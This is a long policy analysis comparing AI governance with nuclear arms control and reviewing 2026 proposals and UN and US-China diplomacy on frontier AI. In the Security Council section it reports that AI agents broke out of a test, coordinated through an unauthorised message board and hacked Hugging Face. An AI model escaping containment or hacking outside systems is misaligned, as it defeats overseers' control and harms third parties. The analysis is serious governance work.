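Four negotiations are too few to prove much, but their results fit well with the idea that agreement is easier when the technology has low value. They fit poorly with the idea that a visible disaster leads to agreement, since the one failure came right after Hiroshima.

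### A visible disaster

Hiroshima made international ownership respectable in Washington, but it also led Stalin to speed up his own bomb project. A disaster caused by a weapon also shows how powerful the weapon is, and it doesn't guarantee a quick response. Dasdan (2026) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that armies first used gas on a large scale in 1915, and that governments banned its use in 1925 but agreed to a full ban only in 1993.

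No biological catastrophe prompted the ban on biological weapons. Japan had spread plague in China decades earlier, but that did not drive the treaty. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists other bans that came before any disaster: those on blinding lasers, nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed, and military bases in Antarctica. The paper suggests that governments find it easier to ban weapons their armed forces do not yet rely on.

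Early bans can fail because nobody knows how a technology will develop. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without violating the ban's wording. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by covering any laser weapon designed to blind people, whatever its power.

No event has demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons, and armed forces and businesses already depend on many AI systems. But nobody yet relies on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contrasts its aim of preventing a future threat with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's aim of containing an existing one, and cites the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. That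 ban is encouraging because it came before armies relied on the weapon. It doesn't show that states would give up superintelligence, which could greatly benefit whoever owns it, because blinding lasers offered armies very little.

### The value of what states give up

Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet governments have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* explains this by weighing a weapon's horror against its military value. Nuclear weapons are uniquely useful for deterring or coercing other states, whereas most armies can do without chemical weapons.

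The missile treaties are the main counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union valued their missiles highly and limited them anyway. But they negotiated only with each other, each gave up something the other also had, and both kept many other nuclear weapons. A government may therefore accept a cap on something it values when it would refuse a ban.

Dasdan compares AI with earlier weapons on eight dimensions and rates it less favourable for agreement on most of them. Dasdan rates AI's value as extreme because it is both military and economic. Advanced AI also has no close substitute, whereas an army without gas can use explosives. Leading in AI brings prestige, while using chemical weapons brings disgrace. These ratings are one author's judgement, though it would be hard to argue that AI is less valuable than nerve gas.

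The comparison is less discouraging for narrow limits on AI. A government that promised never to let AI decide on a nuclear launch would give up very little. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Campbell similarly argued in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that they were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement to slow AI but might cooperate on its most dangerous risks.

### Few holders

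During the Cold War, two governments could settle the main terms of a treaty and bring others along. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, says nuclear cooperation has since broken down partly because three peers now compete, with China as the third.

The number of countries that have a weapon is, by itself, a poor guide to how hard an agreement will be to reach. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, which made a deal harder because the Soviet Union had none to give up in return. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, but most of them had no chemical weapons and did not want any.

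Few organizations have frontier AI, and nearly all of them are subject to the US or Chinese government. Most are companies, which governments can bind by law, as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The bigger difficulty is that more and more organizations acquire any given AI capability over time. Serious negotiations on the NPT began in 1965 and took three years. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if an AI treaty took as long to negotiate, anyone with enough chips might be able to run models as capable as the ones that first worried the negotiators by the time they finished.

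### Mutual vulnerability

In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), which Hatz summarises in her review, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND draw on two nuclear negotiations. They think that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb from spreading. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

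Their account of 1946 fits what Soviet diplomats said at the time, but a fairer plan might have failed too. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, opposed foreign inspectors and thought he could catch up. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

The NPT also locked in an advantage for the five countries that kept their weapons. Most others accepted this because they were not trying to overtake the superpowers and they got something in return. A rival that expects to catch up is much less likely to accept an unequal agreement.

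China is such a rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. American export controls on chips are meant to preserve a lead, so China has the same reason to object to them that the Soviet Union had in 1946. A cap on the size of training runs could instead let Chinese companies catch up while American ones waited at the cap, and the United States might then find the agreement unfair.

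Vulnerability does not make an agreement last, either. The New START treaty expired in February 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes, even though the United States and Russia can still destroy each other.

It is unclear whether AI makes rivals vulnerable in a comparable way. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters the other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its data centres. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which works even after the enemy has struck, sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. A government must therefore know that the project exists, where it is and roughly how far it has got, all of which would be hard to judge if the data centres were hidden.

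The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even AI with general human-level abilities would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack. Countries would then have less need for a desperate race, but the weaker side would also lose one of its strongest reasons to seek a treaty.

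### A shared view of the danger

Finke thinks governments accepted costly and intrusive nuclear inspection because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

The strength of this belief can determine whether racing seems worthwhile. Suppose a government values a clear lead in AI at 10 points and thinks that racing creates some chance of a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 1,000 points. If its rival is holding back, racing is worthwhile only if that chance is below 1%.

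A government that puts the risk at 0.1% will race whatever its rival does. If both sides reason this way, and both would still be better off with mutual restraint, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts the risk at 5% would rather hold back, provided its rival does too. If the rival races, a government that holds back still faces much of the danger and also loses the lead. This is an assurance game, or trust dilemma. Inspection may be enough to solve it, because each side mainly needs to know that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs a punishment that outweighs the gain from cheating.

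Dasdan leans towards seeing AI as a prisoner's dilemma but acknowledges that other researchers disagree. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The two governments would be in an assurance game if both came to believe this, but not if only one did.

The superpowers could agree on the NPT because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They did not need to fear each other's bombs in the same way. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, and that falling costs would then allow many others to get them. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the result as a tacit partnership between the superpowers. The United States and China might likewise both want to keep dangerous AI from criminals and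 terrorists. But Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, so China would lose more than the United States from a rule against spreading them.

American officials have become more willing to discuss the danger. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. In September 2026 the United States and China held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They still agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super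 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

On 19 November, in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

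Both governments evidently worry enough to talk. Neither has yet accepted a limit that would require it to give up much, which would be better evidence of how seriously they take the risk. They may also be worried about different things. Finke points out that the dangers range from AI that escapes human control to engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and that each calls for a different agreement. Talks can still lead to agreements, though. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the NPT.

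### A point where more brings little advantage

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. If it needs 100 surviving warheads and expects to lose 90% of its arsenal, it needs 1,000 warheads, and another thousand would add little to its safety. Zaidi and Dafoe think this plateau in the value of additional weapons makes them easier to limit than AI. In 2021, they saw no obvious plateau for AI.

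The plateau alone did not stop the arms race, partly because each side feared that the other's more accurate missiles would destroy more of its arsenal. But it later let the superpowers cut their stockpiles by thousands without feeling defenceless.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a country's first bomb transforms its position, whereas each improvement in AI adds a further advantage. The essay allows that superintelligence might be an exception, if the first country to build it gained a lasting lead. In either case a government has a reason to keep developing AI, and nothing in late 2026 suggests that it would soon have enough capability to stop.

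### What has changed since 2021

Zaidi and Dafoe prefaced their history of the Baruch Plan with a list of differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Some of these have since narrowed.

| Difference | As Zaidi and Dafoe saw it in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | States ran nuclear technology; private firms lead in AI | Firms still lead, but the US government has shown that it can stop a release |
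| Secrecy | Nuclear work was secret; AI was fairly open | Leading firms keep their best models and methods secret |
| Economic use and spread | AI was already widely used, with lower barriers to entry | Use has grown; building a frontier model is very expensive, but imitating one is much cheaper |
| How easy the risks are to see | A bomb's danger is obvious; accident risks from AI can seem fantastic | Hacking ability is easy to demonstrate; loss of control remains disputed |
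| Difficulty of making it safe | AI is probably harder, because it adapts | Unchanged |
| Verification | Nuclear tests and supplies are easier to monitor | Researchers have workable ideas for tracking chips and large data centres, but not for software |
| Strategic value | Nuclear weapons reach a plateau; AI has none in sight | Unchanged |
| Recent war | The bomb appeared at the end of a catastrophic war | Unchanged |
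| Visible harm | The world had seen two destroyed cities | Unchanged |
| Relations between great powers | Recent allies in 1946, but with incompatible economic systems | Still less hostile than in 1946, though chip controls have made AI more of a contest |
| Knowledge of each other | Great powers know more about each other today | Still true, except for models that companies keep to themselves |

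Frontier AI now looks more like early atomic technology in some respects than it did in 2021, when a sceptic could say that AI was too open, too cheap and too far from government for the 1940s to be much of a guide. It is now secret, expensive and concentrated in a few places, and national security officials take a close interest in it. But its growing economic importance has made it less like atomic energy, which almost nobody's income depended on in 1946. That difference may matter more to a government asked to give something up.

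### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

To see how researchers use the nuclear comparison, Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works. She found them by searching academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then checking the reference lists of the works she found. They all focus mainly on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, did not examine a nuclear case or theory closely enough, or only proposed extending existing law to particular military uses of AI.

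She sorted them into four problem areas. The first is a technology's early years, including whether secrecy gains time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes from Soviet spying on the bomb project that it gains little, and that AI developers should therefore not postpone safety work until just before they build powerful systems. The second is international security, where researchers borrow ideas such as deterrence. The third is institutions and treaties, where the subject is often an "IAEA for AI". The fourth is domestic safety rules, including a proposal to require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear plant operators must.

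Critics think AI differs too much from the technologies covered by past agreements for those precedents to help much. They cite its many uses, its rapid change, and disagreement about how dangerous it is. The AI Frontiers essay adds an economic argument, describing the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Uranium enrichment and plutonium production gave them that control. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers have taken large numbers to China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number that developers need.

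This is a strong argument against relying on chip controls for decades, but a weaker one against using them to gain a few years. Nuclear export controls also leaked, as A. Q. Khan showed, but they still slowed some programmes. The essay argues instead for models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. That comparison also has a weakness, because every country wants aircraft to land safely and none gains a strategic advantage by letting its own aircraft crash.

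Critics can also make the nuclear case look simpler than it was. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay from the Käte Hamburger Kolleg, a German research centre, disputes the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where to draw that line, and governments settled on rules they could agree on, which were not always the most secure. The long quarrel over whether Iran may enrich uranium is an example.

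Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, warn people what to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She is most convincing about concepts. "Second strike" helps a reader see exactly what AI lacks, and "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is easier to criticise because mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine it is modelled on, is so well understood. She is also right that the plans of 1946 widen the range of options. International ownership of AI is harder to dismiss as unthinkable when the US government once proposed the same for atomic energy. But the plan failed, so it shows only that a government can propose such ownership.

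A warning from nuclear history requires AI to resemble nuclear technology more closely than Hatz's reply suggests. Ord's advice is sound only if AI secrets leak about as easily as atomic ones did. Anyone who cites the Baruch Plan against an AI treaty, or the IAEA in favour of one, has to show that the same causes are at work. Hatz accepts that these uses of history need "some minimal commonality", but for a prediction the minimum is quite high. Her sample cannot settle the matter, because she selected works that use nuclear history to give advice on AI. These works show how researchers use the comparison, but not how often it leads them to the right answer.

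None of the three uses justifies copying an institution. Anyone who argues that an AI agency should have inspectors like the IAEA's has to identify what made those inspectors effective and show that AI has an equivalent. The IAEA can count material that is scarce, hard to make and necessary for a bomb. Chips share some of those properties, but a trained model's weights share almost none.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) offers a more practical test based on the kind of AI a government wants to control. A structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain may need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. A frontier model can move from the first group to the second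 within a day if its developer or a thief publishes the weights.

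## Proposals for international supervision of AI and governments' answers

Most plans for international supervision of AI assume that the strongest systems will remain expensive to build and dependent on chips that inspectors can find. These plans draw mainly on nuclear history. In September 2026 governments discussed several of these ideas at the United Nations, and the United States, which has legal authority over most of the leading AI companies, rejected any new global structure.

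The plans differ widely in what they would do to a company that already has the leading system.

| Proposal | Precedent | What happens to a company that already has the leading system |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | The Atomic Development Authority planned in 1946 | It hands over its system and stops developing the most advanced AI |
| Joint laboratory without a monopoly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | It carries on, with a publicly funded competitor |
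| Inspection agency | The IAEA | It keeps its system, admits inspectors and may have to delay or limit a release |
| Chips or other benefits in exchange for restraint | Atoms for Peace and the NPT | It keeps its system under national rules and loses customers in countries that stay out |
| Ban on superintelligence | The ban on blinding lasers | It keeps selling its existing models but may not train a much stronger one |
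| Threatened sabotage | Mutual assured destruction | It keeps its system, but a foreign state may attack its data centres |

### A joint international laboratory

Some researchers want an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that belongs to its member countries. CERN's members share the cost of accelerators that few could afford alone. In the AI laboratory, scientists from many countries would share a large supply of chips. This could spread expertise and pay for safety research, but it would not restrain anyone else, just as CERN has no power to stop other countries from building accelerators.

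In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, the only laboratory that would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work.) Its member governments would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else, though companies could still build AI for narrow tasks. According to Hatz, work by Emery-Xu and colleagues draws more directly on the consultants' report of 1946. They admit that international control would take a lot of sovereignty away from states and that no modern institution resembles it, but think new technologies may need something equally ambitious.

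The biggest problem with a monopoly is that its data centres must be in some country. The planners of 1946 faced the same problem with uranium plants. A country that seized an AI data centre might get a complete copy of the system and the machines to run it. Governments could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and dividing the keys among several members, so the host could not run the model alone. This might work against soldiers who seized the site, but less well against staff who already had access.

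Critics also dislike putting so much power in one organisation. Supporters can answer that a few companies are already gathering that power with little public control. That answer works only if the consortium would be better governed than the companies, which depends on who votes and who can veto. Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to show that governments would accept the moratorium.

A leading company would lose more under this plan than under any other. Congress compensated the owners of fissile material in 1946, when hardly any businesses depended on it. The leading AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so governments would have to pay an enormous amount or legally compel them to hand over the technology.

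### An inspection agency

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Companies would keep their models, but an international authority could inspect any project above a certain level of ability or computing power, require audits, test whether the project met safety standards and restrict its use. Until such an agency existed, companies could voluntarily start doing what it might later require.

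The IAEA as it actually works would be a poor model for an AI agency. The United States and China, as nuclear powers under the NPT, let it inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer, and nearly all the leading AI companies are in those two countries. An AI agency with the same powers would have its strongest inspection rights in countries with few leading AI companies.

Supporters can point to the missile treaties, under which American and Soviet inspectors entered each other's military sites. This shows that great powers can accept inspection when both have something to gain. But each side sent its own inspectors, so neither had to trust an international agency with its secrets.

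Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a way around this in 2023. Their international body would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each national regulator enforced the agreed standards. Members would refuse imports that used AI from uncertified countries. A company would then deal only with its own government, as airlines mostly do. Foreign inspectors would not have to enter a company's offices, but members would have to be willing to shut out American or Chinese products if either government failed certification.

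*Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, by Nabil, argues that one global agency could not handle AI well because the problems differ so much between fields. It proposes updating existing UN bodies instead. This is sensible for medical devices or aviation software, but less convincing for the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford and no existing UN body supervises.

### Chips in exchange for restraint

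In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. As Hatz summarises it, member countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed out. A related idea, sometimes called "non-proliferation+" or "NPT+", would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on how the countries that have it may use it.

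These plans would divide countries into haves and have-nots, as the NPT did. Most of that treaty's members did not want a bomb, but nearly every government wants advanced AI. A country that refused the conditions could also download a Chinese open-weight model without promising anything.

Supporters can reply that the club would still have something to offer, because a free model is of limited use without the chips to run it for millions of people. This is true while good chips are scarce. The case for the club would be far more persuasive if China were a member, since otherwise the plan would look to many governments like an American trade bloc.

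The US government already makes part of this offer. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the government hopes to set the world's standards by getting other countries to adopt American chips, models and rules. It wants them as customers and does not ask for the kind of restraint O'Keefe has in mind.

Of the plans that impose any rules, a chips-for-restraint agreement would suit a leading company best. It would confirm the company's position, as the NPT did for the five nuclear powers. The company would have to meet safety rules and share some benefits, but its own government would help hold back competitors abroad.

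### A ban on superintelligence

The draft treaty of 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations is the most detailed proposal of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it until AI development could go ahead safely. People could keep using existing AI, so a leading company could go on selling its models, but it could not legally repeat the training runs that produced them. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the permitted computing to train. Investors who were counting on the company's next model would lose most of the gains they had hoped for.

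Superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody can say exactly which system would break a ban on it. The drafters try to avoid this problem by limiting the size of training runs, which inspectors can at least estimate. But this limit also blocks large models that might be harmless and very useful, for example in medicine.

Better training methods would gradually make such a limit ineffective, so the draft treaty also restricts research into them. This may be its most troubling feature, because governments would have to police ideas, as the United States did with its "born secret" rule for atomic energy. Supporters accept this because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. People who think that very unlikely will see the treaty as a huge sacrifice for little benefit, and better verification would not settle that disagreement.

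On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled an American version, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A US law would cover most of the leading developers without a treaty. But it would not bind Chinese companies, and any American politician who supports it will have to answer that objection first.

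### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival powers to restrain each other even without a treaty. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence can respond in stages. It can spy on the project, secretly disrupt the training by hacking, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They call deterrence through these threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to make the United States more competitive.

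Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, because a government knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it. AI companies are always training their next model, so a rival government would have to decide which model was dangerous enough to act against. It might wait until it was too late to stop the project, or it could act early and start a war over an ordinary upgrade. Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor also suggests that an attacked programme may move somewhere harder to find.

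Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone calls it a strategy. They suggest that governments build large data centres away from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate. These precautions would make an accidental war less likely. But two governments that could agree on which AI projects justified an attack would already have negotiated much of a treaty.

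Hatz also reviews work by Baum and colleagues, who suggest the opposite use of deterrence, in which threats of retaliation could protect essential AI infrastructure from attack. The two kinds of threat cannot both be fully effective, because a rival that can protect its data centres by threatening severe retaliation has less reason to believe they will be sabotaged.

A company could keep its leading system under this arrangement, but its buildings would become military targets. Its government would probably want to guard them and decide how fast the company developed its AI, so the company might not stay independent for long.

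### What the company heads asked the Security Council for

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July a group of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, spoke to the Council along with Altman and Amodei.

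Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common ways to measure AI's capabilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of power grids and similar systems about new threats. These reported requests were milder than in 2023, when he wanted an authority that could restrict how companies used their models. But he also told the Council, according to Reuters, that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions.

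Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted governments to be able to assess the strongest models and check that others were keeping their promises. Finally, he proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is the easiest of these proposals to agree on, but it would add the least because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop them, with or without AI. A new agreement would be worth having if it required AI developers to test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, and to block that help. That would be much harder to negotiate, because somebody would have to check the models, and people can remove the safeguards from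 open-weight models.

Two findings in Hatz's review suggest some caution about shared safety tests. Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner. Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Exchanging incident reports requires less trust than joint work on safeguards, so it is a reasonable place to start.

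Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, wanted countries to agree on what counts as an incident. Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done, and defenders did need to know how the agents had broken in. He also warned about a few companies and countries having powerful AI that nobody else had. He recommended open-source models as a remedy, though his company makes its money from them. Releasing models openly would also make most of the supervision that Bengio wants much harder.

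### How the governments answered

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said that countries must now regulate it as they had regulated nuclear technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Nuclear regulation took longer than this suggests, since the first attempt failed and the NPT came 22 years later. France argued that the subject belonged in the Security Council because AI makes it easier to learn how to carry out cyber, biological and chemical attacks. France wants common rules within the UN, but President Macron had told the General Assembly the day before that it also intended to join the race to build frontier models, as reported in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

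Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put the control of AI at the centre of the G20, a group of large economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. Britain wants a single set of global safety standards. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it has no inspectors and cannot pass binding rules.

China supported a global framework with the UN as its main channel. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for people to keep the final decision over military AI. In remarks reported by Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and criticised "small circles" that force others to take sides. He was plainly referring to American alliances and export controls. He invited other countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new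 intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed.

China repeated its support for the UN in another Council debate on 24 November, where Fu also warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). None of this commits China to letting inspectors into its data centres. China also promotes open-source AI, and nobody can supervise a freely downloadable model the way the IAEA supervises a reactor. China is more supportive of international institutions than the United States is, but it has not yet shown that it would accept tighter limits.

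Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States and said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to restrain it with a "new global governance structure". He was willing to discuss AI internationally as long as the talks did not "drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

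This was settled policy. Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026), and American officials had said much the same at the UN a year before the September meeting, as Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. They object to sharing control over AI, but not to all government control, since the United States had cut off two models by its own order in June. Because the United States has a veto, the Council cannot impose supervision on American companies unless the US government changes its position.

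Russia agreed people must stay in control of AI but wanted each country to decide how, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. At least two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council therefore opposed giving an international body any real authority over AI.

### The call from smaller powers

Two days before the Council met, 22 leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They represented the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. None of the Security Council's permanent members was on the first list. The appeal stayed open for signature, and by the next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*,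 counted 21 countries.

The leaders wanted companies to test their models before release and let independent experts evaluate them. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI passed certain levels of ability. This 2026 request was more cautious than the General Assembly's 1946 instruction to its atomic energy commission to draft specific proposals.

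Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. They describe a group of mostly Western leaders who see the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks and are trying to start without it. A week before the Council meeting, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A secretary-general can bring governments together and propose such rules but cannot make anyone adopt them.

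These countries have some power of their own. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, urged every country to keep out companies that could not meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). The European Union's market is large enough that exclusion would hurt those companies. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, also signed the appeal. But using market access or chip machines as leverage against American companies would mean a serious dispute with an ally, and the signatories have not threatened to do so.

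### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Altman and Amodei had both called for slower AI development before they spoke at the UN, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). On 10 June, Anthropic had also proposed domestic laws letting governments block dangerous models, backed by fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Two days later, the US government used export law to cut off access to Anthropic's models.

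Amodei gave more detail in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants American law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a company that helps write the rules can make them suit its own products. Anthropic would also benefit if its rivals had to adopt precautions it already takes.

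The waiting period does not fit Sacks's charge very well, because it would most disadvantage whichever company was ahead. The chemical industry helped write the rules for chemical inspections, partly out of self-interest, and the inspections still happened. Congress could address much of the concern by applying the rules only to the most capable models and giving the evaluators funding and authority that the companies do not control. Sacks would have a much better case if the companies then opposed the law.

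### What the United States and China have agreed

The clearest US-Chinese commitments come from the Washington summit of September 2026, because both governments wrote them down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, both of which include a dialogue about the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

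The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", a term the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation over whether to ban the superhuman systems that researchers call superintelligence.

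The November summit in Shenzhen produced stronger language but less in writing. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

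| Subject | Who stated it, and how | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in writing, September | Further talks |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing, September | Setting up the channel |
| "Guardrails" for AI | Trump, aloud, November | Nothing specific |
| AI under human control | China, in its account of the November summit | A general principle |
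| People involved in military decisions | Bessent, aloud, November | Potentially a lot, but there is no agreed text |

Bessent's claim would be the most important of these if both governments confirmed it. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. A promise about all military decisions would go much further, and officials would have to settle whether it covered, for example, air-defence systems that have seconds to react.

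The incident channel is more modest but could be useful soon. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other, the first country's government could quickly tell the other that it had not ordered an attack. The quoted texts do not define an incident or specify what either side must disclose, so for now each government can decide for itself when to use the channel.

### Requests to delete or supervise a particular model

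The governments that wanted rules asked for standards that would apply to every developer of sufficiently powerful AI. The 22 leaders named no company or model in their appeal, and neither ABC News nor Xinhua reports any government asking the Security Council to have a particular model deleted or placed under international supervision.

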